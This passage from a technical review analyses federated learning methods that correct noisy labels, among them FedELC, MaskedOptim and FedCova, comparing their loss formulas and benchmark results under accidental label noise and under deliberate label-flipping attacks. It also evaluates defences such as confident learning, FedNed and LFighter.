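If the classification loss were ordinary cross-entropy, with the label as the target, the condition would depend on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. Another class would overtake the given one if it were more than $e^{2\alpha}$ times as probable, a threshold of 1.49 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2.72 for $\alpha = 0.5$. In the example the ratio is 1.86, so the outcome is the same under both readings. The outcomes can differ when predictions are spread over many classes. For instance, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 differ by less than 0.2, but their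 ratio is 2, which exceeds the threshold of 1.49 for $\alpha = 0.2$.

The scaling of the terms matters more. PENCIL's printed loss divides only the classification and entropy terms by the number of classes, $C$, so the given class gets a bonus of $C\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bonus is 1, and no other class can overtake the given one. Yet PENCIL corrected about 23,000 labels when Yi and Wu used these values, so their code may weight the compatibility term less than the formula does. The margins of 0.2 and 0.5 likewise hold for the printed losses of FedELC and MaskedOptim, so it is worth checking the code before relying on them.

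### Disagreement is not the same as error

The condition for changing a label compares two probabilities from the same model and does not involve the true class. The compatibility term therefore penalises inconsistency between the learned and the given label, whichever is right.

If attackers label their horses "cat" and hold 30% of all horses in the federation, an ideal global model gives a horse a probability of 0.7 for "horse" and 0.3 for "cat". The difference is 0.4, so FedELC would correct the flipped label, but MaskedOptim would keep it. If the attackers hold 45% of the horses, the difference is only 0.1, and the compatibility term keeps the flipped label in both methods. The term also keeps accidental label errors when the model is uncertain. With 100 classes, predictions early in training are often spread so widely that no class leads another by 0.2.

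If the attackers hold 65% of the horse images, which is possible when horses are rare, the model gives a horse image a probability of 0.65 for "cat". An honest client's correct "horse" label then conflicts with the model's prediction, so FedELC changes it to "cat", while MaskedOptim keeps it. A larger $\alpha$ therefore helps preserve the original labels, including correct ones when the model is poisoned and wrong ones when the model is good. The honest client is also more likely to be placed in the noisy group, because its correct labels have high losses under the poisoned model.

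These examples hold the prediction fixed, but the client trains the model while it corrects the labels. A label-flipping client's data contains only horses labelled "cat", so in the first steps its copy of the model moves towards the flipped labels. Whether any label gets corrected depends on how quickly the labels change compared with the model, so faster correction could be one advantage of a high label learning rate.

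Tanaka and colleagues found some evidence that joint optimisation fails to correct consistent label errors, although their experiment involved no attacker. They replaced CIFAR-10's labels with new ones made by clustering the images, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Only 62.5% of the new labels were correct, but images with similar features received the same label. Training loss was lower than with 30% symmetric noise, which contains fewer errors, and the method did not correct the labels adequately. They conclude that optimised labels are not necessarily the best ones. Label flipping also produces consistent errors, for example when every horse is labelled as a cat.

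### How the entropy term can harden a mistake

The entropy term rewards confidence in whichever class already has the highest predicted probability. This speeds up the correction of a wrong label if the prediction is right, but makes the model more confident in its mistake if not.

A case with two plausible classes shows how this interacts with the compatibility term. Let $x$ be the probability of the class other than the given one, and assume that the soft label always keeps pace with the prediction. FedELC's total loss for the image, read as reverse cross-entropy, then peaks between two low points, at $x = 0$, where the model is certain of the given class, and $x = 1$, where it is certain of the other class. Gradient descent moves the prediction toward the low point on its side of the peak.

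Without the entropy term, the top of the hill is at $x = 0.60$, the point where the soft label changes class. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is at about 0.56. Suppose an honest client has an image of a fluffy cat, correctly labelled "cat", and the global model gives "dog" a probability of 0.58. Training without the entropy term would return the prediction to "cat", but adding the term moves both the prediction and the label to "dog". This calculation treats the image in isolation, but in a real network other images of cats would also influence the prediction.

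The loss is zero at the low point $x = 0$ and 0.54 at the other low point, $x = 1$. A model that has memorised every given label, including the wrong ones, therefore has the lowest loss. Joint optimisation corrects labels only because training starts from a model that has not memorised them and stops before it does. The higher loss at $x = 1$ helps in one way, by letting the compatibility term penalise a collapse to a single class without a class prior. If a client's labels all became "cat", each image with another given label would add 0.54 to the loss.

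Too large an entropy weight can ruin training even when the label noise is accidental. When Tanaka and colleagues raised the weight from 0.8 to 2.0 at 70% symmetric noise, validation accuracy fell from 85.5% to 30.3%. At 30% noise, the same change lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. This is probably because more of the predictions are wrong under heavy noise, so the entropy term reinforces more mistakes.

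MaskedOptim reduces this danger by lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 and applying the entropy term only to the 80% of each batch with the smallest losses. In a batch of 64, the model's predictions can then remain uncertain for the 13 or so images it fits worst. With these settings, the top of the hill is at about 0.72 for the images that keep the entropy term and 0.75 for the rest.

The fixed share of 80% is high for a client with many wrong labels. If half of a client's labels are wrong, at least 30 of every 80 images that pass are mislabelled, even if the losses rank all the images perfectly. Like any small-loss filter, the mask also lets through flipped labels that the client's model has already learned, and the entropy term then makes the model more confident in those predictions.

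### MaskedOptim's changes to the models

MaskedOptim also limits how far a noisy client's model can influence the global one. Before sending its weights, the client blends them with the global model it received:

$$w_k \leftarrow 0.8\,w_k + 0.2\,w_{\text{global}} = w_{\text{global}} + 0.8\,(w_k - w_{\text{global}}).$$

Jiang and colleagues call this pre-merging and describe it as a way for the client to retain some global knowledge. The right-hand side shows that it shortens the client's update by a fifth without changing its direction. Pre-merging depends on the client's cooperation, so a Byzantine client can skip it.

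The server, for its part, replaces the weighted average with the geometric median, the point $\mu$ with the smallest total distance to the clients' models:

$$\mu = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_i \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert_2 .$$

This has no direct formula, so the server estimates it step by step. It starts from the plain average. It then weights each model by one over its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats these two operations up to ten times for each group of parameters. If four clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for a single parameter, the plain average is 3.08, which is also the result FedAvg would give if the clients had equal amounts of data. The first step lowers the estimate to 1.89 and the second to 1.39.

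Unlike FedELC's distance weighting, the geometric median does not depend on the division into clean and noisy clients, so a noisy client mistaken for a clean one gets no advantage in the aggregation. But the printed algorithm does not weight clients by how much data they have, so a client with 100 images counts as much as one with 10,000. It also gives less weight to an honest client whose unusual data makes its model unusual.

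Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with accidental noise. Removing the mask lowered accuracy from 72.41% to 70.25%. Using plain averaging instead of the geometric median lowered accuracy only to 71.74%, but using FedELC's distance weighting lowered it to 70.10%.

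## Results when labels are wrong by accident

The label errors in this section are either accidental or simulate accidental ones. Most comparisons of these methods use the same test with small variations. Researchers divide CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, and ten randomly chosen clients train in each of 120 rounds. The share of wrong labels rises evenly from zero at the first client to 40% or 80% at the last, so it averages 20% or 40%. The researchers score the global model on 10,000 correctly labelled test images.

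Each client has its own noise rate, as in the FedNoisy benchmark's localised noise. But symmetric errors can produce any of the ten labels, so a client with no horse images still ends up with images labelled "horse". These errors may be easy to detect with a good global model.

The usual scores are precision and recall, calculated for each class and then averaged. Recall for "dog" is the share of real dogs that the model classifies as dogs, and precision is the share of images classified as dogs that really are dogs. CIFAR-10's test set has the same number of images in each class, so average recall equals accuracy. A gap between the two scores shows that the model favours some classes. For example, a model that classifies all of 100 cats correctly but classifies 60 of 100 dogs as cats has an average recall of 70% and an average precision of 81%.

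### Light noise and heavy noise

Jiang and colleagues compared MaskedOptim with sixteen other methods on clients whose data was fairly strongly skewed (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5). The table shows nine of the methods. The median takes the middle value of each model weight across clients, and Krum keeps only the client model closest to its neighbours. In "joint optimisation", each client runs the method of Tanaka and colleagues on its own data.

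| Method | Precision, symmetric to 40% | Recall, symmetric to 40% | Precision, symmetric to 80% | Recall, symmetric to 80% | Recall, asymmetric to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.10 | 62.96 | 49.44 | 45.34 | 64.65 |
| Median | 68.40 | 63.67 | 52.35 | 48.28 | 64.89 |
| Krum | 33.46 | 36.27 | 25.18 | 28.44 | 24.79 |
| Co-teaching | 72.13 | 66.42 | 48.20 | 43.90 | 64.45 |
| Joint optimisation | 57.71 | 57.32 | 52.40 | 52.12 | 54.31 |
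| FedRN | 58.92 | 46.56 | 54.67 | 50.24 | 41.29 |
| FedNoRo | 71.01 | 70.81 | 59.10 | 57.38 | 72.57 |
| FedELC | 73.03 | 71.21 | 60.21 | 59.77 | 73.45 |
| MaskedOptim | 73.44 | 71.31 | 64.80 | 61.66 | 73.53 |

Joint optimisation performs worse than FedAvg under light noise and better under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it replaces the given labels with predictions, which can be less accurate than the labels when noise is light. With noise up to 40%, about 80% of the given labels are correct, while the model classifies fewer than 60% of test images correctly. With noise up to 80%, only about 20% of the noisiest clients' labels are correct, so even a mediocre model can improve on them.

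FedRN's recall is higher under heavy symmetric noise than under light noise, so the wrong labels are probably not its main problem here. Jiang and colleagues gave each client one neighbour, while Kim and colleagues got their best results with two or more. Krum probably does badly because it keeps just one of the ten models in each round, and that model has trained on only about 500 images.

Under light noise, MaskedOptim beats FedAvg by 8.4 points in recall but only 1.3 in precision. FedAvg's low recall comes mostly from favouring some classes, and skewed data seems to cause this more than wrong labels do. On a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, FedAvg's precision and recall differ by 0.2 points when clients have the same class mix and by 8.0 points when the split is skewed with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. FedNoRo, FedELC and MaskedOptim all use logit adjustment to counter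 this bias.

MaskedOptim's lead over FedELC is less certain than the table suggests. The table gives FedELC a recall of 73.45% for asymmetric noise and 72.82% for a mixture of the two noise types, but Jiang and colleagues reported 74.65% and 73.80% in the original FedELC paper. Both original scores are higher than MaskedOptim's 73.53% and 72.91%. Under heavy symmetric noise, where the two papers report nearly the same score for FedELC, MaskedOptim leads by about two points.

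### How much comes from correcting labels

FedNoRo sorts clients and weights their models much as FedELC does, but does not estimate new labels. Under heavy noise, FedNoRo gains 12.0 points of recall over FedAvg, FedELC gains 14.4 and MaskedOptim gains 16.3. Learning the labels therefore adds two to four points over FedNoRo under heavy noise, and half a point under light noise.

The ablation in the FedELC paper suggests the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues removed logit adjustment and distance weighting, but never label correction. They used milder skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0) and symmetric noise up to 40%.

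| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FedELC | 76.81 | 76.72 |
| Without distance weighting | 76.44 | 76.28 |
| Without logit adjustment | 75.50 | 75.33 |
| Without either | 74.89 | 74.77 |
| FedAvg | 75.85 | 73.58 |

The version without either still sorts clients and corrects labels. Compared with FedAvg, it gains 1.2 points of recall and loses 1.0 point of precision, so correction on its own achieves little in this setting. It could achieve more under heavy noise, which the ablation does not cover.

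The MaskedOptim ablation is harder to interpret because two of its figures conflict. Average recall should equal accuracy on this test set, but the full method has a recall of 71.31% and an accuracy of 72.41%. For the other four versions tested, the two figures agree to within 0.01 points. The accuracy figures given earlier favour the geometric median over plain averaging, but if the recall figure is correct, plain averaging did slightly better, with 71.75%. The mask still helps in that case, since removing it lowers recall to 70.24% and precision from 73.43% to 72.16%.

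Jiang and colleagues also compared the estimated labels with the true ones, which they had saved before adding noise. Both FedELC and MaskedOptim estimated labels more accurately than joint optimisation. Jiang and colleagues describe the label accuracy of FedELC and MaskedOptim as similar, so MaskedOptim's better classification under heavy noise probably does not come from better labels. They present the results as curves without printed values. The curves should be compared with the labels' initial accuracy, because many labels are correct to begin with. If the maximum noise rate is 40% and the server sorts clients perfectly, about 70% of the labels in the noisy half are already correct.

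Both methods appear insensitive to their settings. Jiang and colleagues found that FedELC performs steadily across a range of compatibility and entropy weights, and they recommend keeping both below 0.5. A very small learning rate for the labels lowered performance slightly. But these tests used noise of up to 40%, where correction contributes little, so its settings could have little effect. A longer warm-up improved the final model, and MaskedOptim extends it from 20 rounds to 30.

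### FedENLC's gain comes from its loss function

*FedENLC* reports much higher scores than FedELC on the same test. The table gives precision and recall on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | FedAvg | FedELC | FedENLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric to 40%, mild skew | 75.85 / 73.58 | 76.81 / 76.72 | 82.80 / 81.62 |
| Symmetric to 80%, mild skew | 57.41 / 54.74 | 68.22 / 66.61 | 75.79 / 74.48 |
| Symmetric to 80%, stronger skew | 49.44 / 45.34 | 60.31 / 59.67 | 69.93 / 64.56 |
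| Asymmetric to 40%, stronger skew | 74.29 / 64.66 | 75.78 / 74.65 | 79.32 / 73.34 |

On CIFAR-100 with mild skew and symmetric noise up to 40%, FedENLC reached a recall of 49.89%, compared with 43.65% for FedELC. It is also about 10% faster per round, because fewer clients correct their labels.

Nearly all of the improvement depends on combining ordinary and reverse cross-entropy in the first stage. In the ablation, which uses mixed noise and mild skew, replacing this combination with ordinary cross-entropy lowered recall from 81.24% to 75.37%, below FedELC's 77.24%. The change also affects training after the warm-up, because clients that do not correct labels keep using the first-stage loss until the end.

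When every client in the noisy group corrected its labels, instead of only the selected clients, recall fell by 1.2 points with mild skew and by 3.3 points with stronger skew. The ablation does not include a version without correction, so it does not show whether correction helps the selected clients.

The loss function is not enough by itself either. Jiang and colleagues combined it with FedAvg, using different weights for the two terms, and got a recall of 72.83% for mixed noise. The same combination, which does not sort clients or correct labels, reached 66.25% under symmetric noise up to 80%, almost equal to FedELC's 66.61%.

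Differences in code could account for part of the gap with FedELC, because the CIFAR-10 scores for FedAvg and FedELC match the 2024 figures to the second decimal and were probably copied. Some other scores changed a lot, such as Krum's recall, which rose from 40.41% to 65.35% in the first setting. The 16.6% relative gain in recall over FedELC stated in the text for heavy noise and stronger skew also doesn't match the table, where the figures give 8.2%.

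### Human errors, many classes and text

Artificial noise is a poor guide to how much damage human errors do. In CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by paid online workers, about 40% of the labels are wrong, the same as the average in the symmetric test with noise up to 80%. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, FedAvg reached a recall of 73.40% on the human labels and 45.34% on the artificial ones. Human errors may do less damage because they concentrate on ambiguous images, or because they affect all clients about equally here, whereas the artificial test has some clients with almost no correct labels. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

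Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, compared eighteen methods on human labels, artificial noise and a text dataset. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. For the "few classes" columns, they sorted the images by class, cut them into small blocks and gave each client a few. FedProx is FedAvg with a penalty that keeps each client's weights close to the global model's.

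| Method | CIFAR-10-N, same mix | CIFAR-10-N, Dirichlet 0.5 | CIFAR-10-N, few classes | CIFAR-100-N, same mix | CIFAR-100-N, Dirichlet 0.5 | CIFAR-100-N, few classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.38 | 72.96 | 64.10 | 57.16 | 55.56 | 44.22 |
| FedProx | 87.68 | 79.23 | 68.83 | 54.47 | 54.40 | 44.46 |
| FedNoRo | 87.08 | 81.41 | 77.14 | 55.59 | 49.54 | 52.70 |
| FedELC | 87.58 | 82.30 | 78.10 | 55.87 | 53.02 | 53.07 |

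When clients have the same class mix, FedAvg is slightly better than FedELC on both datasets, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. FedELC's advantage on CIFAR-10-N appears only when the data is skewed, and FedNoRo achieves most of the same gain. This again suggests that the methods help mainly by dealing with skew. In the MaskedOptim paper's version of the test with equal class mixes, the correction methods have slightly higher recall, at 87.47% for FedELC and 87.77% for MaskedOptim, compared with 87.25% for FedAvg.

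On CIFAR-100-N, FedAvg also came first at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Correction is probably harder with a hundred classes because the model is less accurate and its predictions are spread over more classes. Under artificial noise on CIFAR-100, FedELC came first in only two of the benchmark's twelve settings, both with noise up to 80%, while Co-teaching came first in six. On CIFAR-10, FedELC came first in nine of twelve.

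Results on text support label correction even less. Jiang and colleagues used AGNews, a dataset of 120,000 news articles in four categories, with artificially introduced label errors. With symmetric noise up to 40%, they report F1 scores of 65.10% for FedProx, 63.13% for FedAvg, 63.01% for MaskedOptim, 61.13% for FedELC and only 37.91% for joint optimisation. With noise up to 80%, FedProx scored 61.82%, while MaskedOptim and FedELC scored slightly above 57%.

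In FNBench, the geometric median with ordinary local training scored 65.12% on AGNews at the lower noise level. MaskedOptim uses the same kind of aggregation and scored two points lower, so its treatment of noisy clients may lower accuracy here. FedNoRo's scores are two points higher in FNBench than in the MaskedOptim paper for all four noise patterns, high enough to beat MaskedOptim each time.

Both papers used FastText, a small classifier that averages the vectors of the words in an article. The results are therefore weak evidence about large language models, which are extensively pretrained and could recognise some wrong labels without first learning the task from the labelled data.

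### Batch size can reverse the ranking

Some ordinary training choices affect accuracy more than the choice of method does. Jiang and colleagues varied the batch size on CIFAR-10 with mild skew and symmetric noise up to 40%, and measured the F1 score.

| Method | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.51 | 73.43 | 64.34 |
| Co-teaching | 79.73 | 72.95 | 66.30 |
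| FedRN | 76.18 | 67.46 | 52.73 |
| FedNoRo | 78.30 | 73.26 | 69.06 |
| FedELC | 77.87 | 74.11 | 69.87 |

The common test uses batches of 64. Halving the batch size to 32 raises FedAvg's score by six points and puts it ahead of FedELC. A client with 500 images takes about 16 gradient steps per pass with batches of 32, but only eight with batches of 64. Jiang and colleagues explain that larger batches leave local models less trained after a fixed number of rounds. Much of FedAvg's weakness in the common test may therefore come from too little training rather than wrong labels.

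Changing the network can also change which method scores higher. With the 34-layer version of the same design, FedAvg scored 76.87% and FedELC 75.75%. With the 50-layer version, FedAvg scored 71.34% and FedELC 75.11%.

Jiang and colleagues also found that models trained on noisy labels concentrate their features in fewer directions, which makes classes harder to tell apart. To counter this, they added a loss term that penalises correlation between the numbers that make up an image's features. Under symmetric noise, the term raised FedAvg from 73.38% to 75.69% and Co-teaching from 72.93% to 77.78%. FedELC stayed at about 74.2%, so FedAvg with the term outperformed it without estimating labels.

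Test accuracy peaked early, before the network memorised wrong labels, when clients had the same class mix and the same noise rate. This peak did not appear consistently when noise rates differed. Networks may still fit correct labels first in that case, but without a visible peak, the server has no clear signal for when to end the warm-up.

The benchmark also gives some idea of the random variation. FedELC's score for the same setting is 74.77% in the main comparison, 74.11% in the batch-size test and 74.20% in the test of the extra loss term. Differences of less than a point between methods therefore mean little, including MaskedOptim's 0.1-point lead over FedELC in recall under light noise.

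### Who ran the comparisons

Most comparisons in this field come from researchers who developed one of the competing methods and know their own method best. This is true of FNBench, whose lead author also led the work on FedELC, MaskedOptim and FedLSR (a method that regularises each client's local training). The lead author of FedNoRo is also a co-author of FNBench. FNBench includes five methods designed specifically for federated learning with noisy labels, and three of them share authors with it. FedNoisy has no authors in common with FedELC or MaskedOptim.

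Jiang and colleagues report in the benchmark that their own method, FedLSR, scored around 5% on CIFAR-100, where FedAvg scored around 40% under light noise. They also recommend that researchers look for simpler methods, because plain FedAvg and FedProx did well.

The choice of settings is a more practical concern than bias. Jiang and colleagues mostly used the values from the original papers and acknowledge that more careful tuning could improve some methods. For example, Co-teaching always rejected 20% of examples, although the average share of wrong labels was 40% in the harder tests. This handicap is realistic because a server does not know the noise rate, but it makes the scores a poor measure of Co-teaching's best performance.

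### FedCova: checking labels against everyone else's

*FedCova* (Zhong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used a different kind of noise, in which some clients have only correct labels and the others all have the same share of wrong ones. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those above, but they cover a case that the common test omits, in which most of a client's labels are wrong in the same way.

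FedCova describes each class by the covariance matrix of its features, which records how the numbers that represent an image vary together. Local training pushes the classes towards different directions in feature space. A small constant is added to each matrix so that the network does not have to separate the given labels perfectly. Clients send these matrices to the server, which averages them for each class, weighting each client's matrix by its number of examples with that label.

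Before a client checks its labels, it subtracts its own contribution from the average. If $n_{m,j}$ of the $N_j$ examples labelled $j$ belong to client $m$, the matrix it uses for class $j$ is

$$\Sigma_{j \setminus m} = \frac{N_j \Sigma_j - n_{m,j}\Sigma_{m,j}}{N_j - n_{m,j}} .$$

The client's wrong labels then no longer count directly as evidence for themselves, although they still influence the shared network. The same subtraction would work for the class thresholds described earlier. Client A, with 20 dogs and a threshold of 0.9, would subtract its own contribution from the shared threshold of 0.66 and get $(66 - 18)/80 = 0.60$. In a federation of two, A would learn B's exact threshold this way, so the subtraction preserves privacy only if there are many other clients.

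Zhong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with skewed clients. In the table, "60/70" means 60% of clients are noisy and 70% of their labels are wrong. FedNed requires a clean public dataset.

| Method | Symmetric 40/50 | Symmetric 60/70 | Symmetric 80/70 | Asymmetric 40/50 | Asymmetric 60/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.43 | 52.87 | 22.27 | 71.23 | 43.40 |
| FedCorr | 84.87 | 67.21 | 48.15 | 62.66 | 30.66 |
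| FedNoRo | 81.51 | 71.93 | 30.23 | 85.72 | 33.42 |
| FedNed | 82.38 | 77.11 | 48.98 | 79.73 | 74.67 |
| FedCova | 86.52 | 80.71 | 64.99 | 87.84 | 87.29 |

The methods differ most clearly under asymmetric 60/70 noise. Most of a noisy client's labels are wrong, but only 42% are wrong across the whole federation, so the correct label is still more common there. This favours a method that compares a client's labels with those of all the others, and FedCova scores less than a point lower than under 40/50 noise.

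FedCorr did worse than FedAvg in five of the six asymmetric settings that Zhong and colleagues tested. Its noise score rises when a client's predictions scatter in many directions. If most of a client's cat images are labelled "dog", the network can learn that rule and make confident, tightly clustered predictions, so the client may look clean. FedCorr would then use that client to help train the model that corrects the other clients' labels. FedNoRo's 33.42% has a standard deviation of 37.8 points over the last five rounds, so its accuracy varied widely and the average is a poor measure of its performance.

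Label correction again accounts for only part of the result. Under symmetric 60/70 noise, FedCova reached 80.71% accuracy with correction and 77.88% without it, still higher than every other method tested. Making the added constant very small lowered accuracy much more, to 69.47%. Zhong and colleagues did not test FedELC, MaskedOptim or FedENLC, so it is unclear how FedCova compares with joint label optimisation.

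Results on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photos with about 39% of its labels wrong, depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Jiang and colleagues divided the photos randomly among the clients, started from a pretrained network and reported the best test accuracy reached during training. This was 69.26% for FedAvg, 70.62% for FedNoRo, 71.64% for FedELC and 71.89% for MaskedOptim. Robust FL, which aligns clients' average features for each class, reached 71.77%, although it was among the weakest methods on CIFAR-10. Zhong and colleagues used a skewed division of the photos and reported 41.07% for FedAvg, 36.42% for FedNoRo and 61.42% for FedCova.

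## Results when clients flip labels on purpose

An attacker who relabels every horse as a cat wants the global model to classify horses as cats, and may want nothing else to change. With ten equally common classes, complete success lowers overall accuracy by only about ten points, a drop that skewed data can cause without any attacker. Jebreel and colleagues therefore also report source-class accuracy, which is the share of horses that the model still classifies correctly, and the attack success rate, which is the share of horses that it classifies as cats.

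The previous section's scores for FedELC and MaskedOptim come from tests with accidental noise and include neither measure, so the formulas are a better guide to how joint label optimisation behaves under attack. Confident learning, the source of CLC's thresholds, has however been tested against label flipping.

### Confident learning on an attacked client

In *Confident federated learning to tackle label flipped data poisoning attacks* (2023), Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues had each client run confident learning on its own data and leave out the suspect examples before training. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and reported that the filter detected mislabelled examples with more than 85% accuracy. This figure could be the share of all labels that the filter judged correctly, in which case a filter that flags nothing would score 90% on a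 client with 10% flipped labels. It could also be the share of flipped labels that the filter found, in which case up to 15% of them stayed in the training data.

*Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025) extends the method to audio. As in the original, the client trains several copies of the model so that it can check each label with a copy that wasn't trained on it. But each copy is still trained on the client's other flipped labels, which limits what the filter can detect.

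Suppose a client has 100 cats and 100 horses and relabels a share $f$ of the horses as cats. An ideal model trained on this data gives every horse a probability of $f$ for "cat" and $1-f$ for "horse". The class thresholds are

$$t_{\text{horse}} = 1-f, \qquad t_{\text{cat}} = \frac{100 \times 1 + 100f \times f}{100 + 100f} = \frac{1+f^2}{1+f}.$$

When a client relabels a fraction $f$ of its horses as cats, each relabelled horse just reaches the threshold for "horse". It misses the threshold for "cat", because its "cat" score, $f$, is below that threshold, $(1+f^2)/(1+f)$, whenever $f$ is below 1. In theory, then, the filter finds every flipped label even if the client has flipped 90% of its horses. If the client flips all of them, as in the standard attack, the filter finds none, because "horse" then has no threshold.

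Real filters fail sooner, partly because predictions scatter around the ideal values. A relabelled horse with a slightly low "horse" probability reaches neither threshold and stays in the data. A client that has flipped 95 of its 100 horses also has only five left from which to compute the horse threshold. Ovi and Gangopadhyay acknowledge that their filter works only up to a certain share of flipped labels. Above that share, their server looks for attacked clients by clustering the activations of each client's model class by class, and removes suspicious clients before averaging.

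### FedNed: using bad models as negative examples

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation*, address clients with more than 90% wrong labels, and name deliberate poisoning as one possible cause. In a test with eight clean clients and two that had 99% wrong labels, they varied the weight of one client's model in the average. Giving weight to a noisy client's model severely reduced the global model's accuracy, and they conclude that its weight should be zero. FedNoRo's distance weighting cannot reduce the weight to zero, because it leaves every noisy client at least 37% of its normal weight.

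FedNed needs a public set of images on the server, but they can be unlabelled. The server runs each client's model on them several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the predictions. If these averaged predictions have high entropy, the server treats the client as extremely noisy and excludes its model from the average of client models. It then trains the global model to disagree with the excluded model on the public images. In the next round, the excluded client trains two models, one on its given labels and one on pseudo-labels from the global model. The server can include the second model in the average if it passes the entropy test.

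A targeted attacker can pass the entropy test without manipulating it. If the attacker relabels one class out of ten, say by labelling horses as cats, about 90% of its labels are still correct and its model makes the wrong classification confidently, so the server has no reason to exclude it.

Excluding a label flipper's model could backfire. Lu and colleagues make the global model disagree with an excluded model by taking the reciprocal of each of the excluded model's outputs and applying the softmax. If the excluded model gives a photo of a dog the probabilities $(0.05, 0.90, 0.05)$ for cat, dog and horse, the reciprocals are about 20, 1.1 and 20, and the training target becomes roughly half "cat" and half "horse". This target makes sense if the excluded model is wrong about nearly everything, but a label flipper's model that is right about the dog would teach the global model to reject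 a correct answer.

### The attacker controls the filter

Every method that corrects labels on the client relies on the client to run the code as intended. An attacker can skip the filter, or run it and flip the labels afterwards. The server receives a model in either case and cannot verify whether the client corrected any labels.

Correction repairs only the data of clients that want it repaired. In a pure label-flipping attack, the honest clients' labels are all correct, so correcting them can only introduce errors. Correction still helps if honest clients also have accidental errors. It also makes sense if the client is a victim rather than an attacker, for example if a contractor who labels scans for a hospital has tampered with the labels. The hospital then has good reason to run the filter, and the confident-learning defence is best suited to this case.

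### When attackers hold most of a class

Correcting honest clients' labels becomes dangerous once the global model has learned the flipped labels, as in the earlier example, where attackers hold 65% of all horses and label them "cat". The table extends that example to other attacker shares, again assuming an ideal global model. The last two columns show what FedELC and MaskedOptim do to an honest client's correct "horse" label before the final merging step, assuming a fixed prediction.

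| Attackers' share of all horses | Loss of a correct "horse" label | Loss of a flipped "cat" label | FedELC | MaskedOptim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 1.20 | keeps it | keeps it |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | keeps it | keeps it |
| 65% | 1.05 | 0.43 | changes it to "cat" | keeps it |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 | changes it to "cat" | changes it to "cat" |

When the share of flipped labels exceeds 50%, correct labels have higher losses than flipped ones, so a small-loss filter discards the correct labels and keeps the flipped ones. FedELC starts to rewrite correct labels at 60%, and MaskedOptim at 75%. The damage can then compound, because each honest client that relabels its horse images raises the share of flipped labels for the other clients.

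The outcome depends on the attackers' share of the class, which can be large even if few clients attack. In Jebreel and colleagues' most skewed test, only ten of the 100 clients hold the digit 7. Seven attackers among those ten would make up 7% of all clients but 70% of those holding the class. This is a serious weakness for detecting the rare conditions that hospitals care about most.

Sorting clients by loss can also put honest clients in the noisy group. At a flipped share of 65%, an honest client with equal numbers of cats and horses has an average loss of about 0.52, while an attacker with the same mix has about 0.22, so a server that compares overall losses would treat the honest clients as noisy. The outcome is less clear with FedNoRo's per-class losses, because honest clients then stand out in the "horse" column and attackers in the "cat" column.

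Class thresholds protect honest clients better than a fixed margin does. With $f = 0.65$ in the formulas above, now applied to the whole federation, the threshold is 0.35 for "horse" and 0.86 for "cat". An honest client's image of a horse has a "cat" probability of 0.65, which is below the "cat" threshold, so it keeps its label even though the model would classify it as a cat. Keeping the label does not undo the attack, because the global model also learns from the attackers' labels, which make up 65% of the labels for horses.

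### LFighter: looking for contradictions in the updates

The server cannot inspect the labels, but it receives the updates. Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum limit the influence of unusual updates. The tests below also include two related rules, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values of each model weight and averages the rest. Multi-Krum averages several models, while Krum keeps only one.

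All these rules work on the whole model, where a targeted attack is hard to see. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train on CIFAR-10 twice, first with correct labels and then with its cat images relabelled as dogs. The two updates, each with about 11 million numbers, differed by only 0.41 degrees in direction and less than 0.01% in length. When they compared only the weights that lead to the outputs for "cat" and "dog", the angle was 115 degrees and the poisoned update was nearly three times as long.

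This happens because the gradient contains the term $p - y$. If the global model gives a horse equal probabilities for "cat" and "horse", then $p - y$ for cat, dog and horse is $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$ on an honest client and $(-0.5, 0, 0.5)$ on an attacker who labels it "cat". The two clients' values are exactly opposite for cat and horse and equal for the other classes. As training goes on, the errors for the other classes shrink, but this conflict remains.

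Their defence, LFighter, uses the conflict as follows when clients' class mixes are equal or mildly skewed.

1. For each class, the server adds up the lengths of all clients' gradients for the weights that lead to that output. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
2. It divides the clients into two clusters by their gradients for these two classes.
3. For each client, it finds the widest angle between that client's gradient and any other in the same cluster. It averages these angles over the cluster and multiplies the result by the cluster's share of the clients.
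4. It excludes the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining models with FedAvg.

Attackers who share a goal send similar updates, so their cluster is usually tight. Suppose eight attackers have an average widest angle of 30 degrees and twelve honest clients have one of 80 degrees. The scores are $0.4 \times 30 = 12$ and $0.6 \times 80 = 48$, and the server excludes the attackers because their score is lower. With twelve attackers and eight honest clients, the scores are 18 and 32, and the server still excludes the attackers. LFighter can therefore work when attackers are the majority, which is when majority voting fails.

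LFighter always excludes a cluster, even if no client is an attacker. A few honest hospitals with similar patients could form the smaller and tighter cluster, and LFighter would leave them out.

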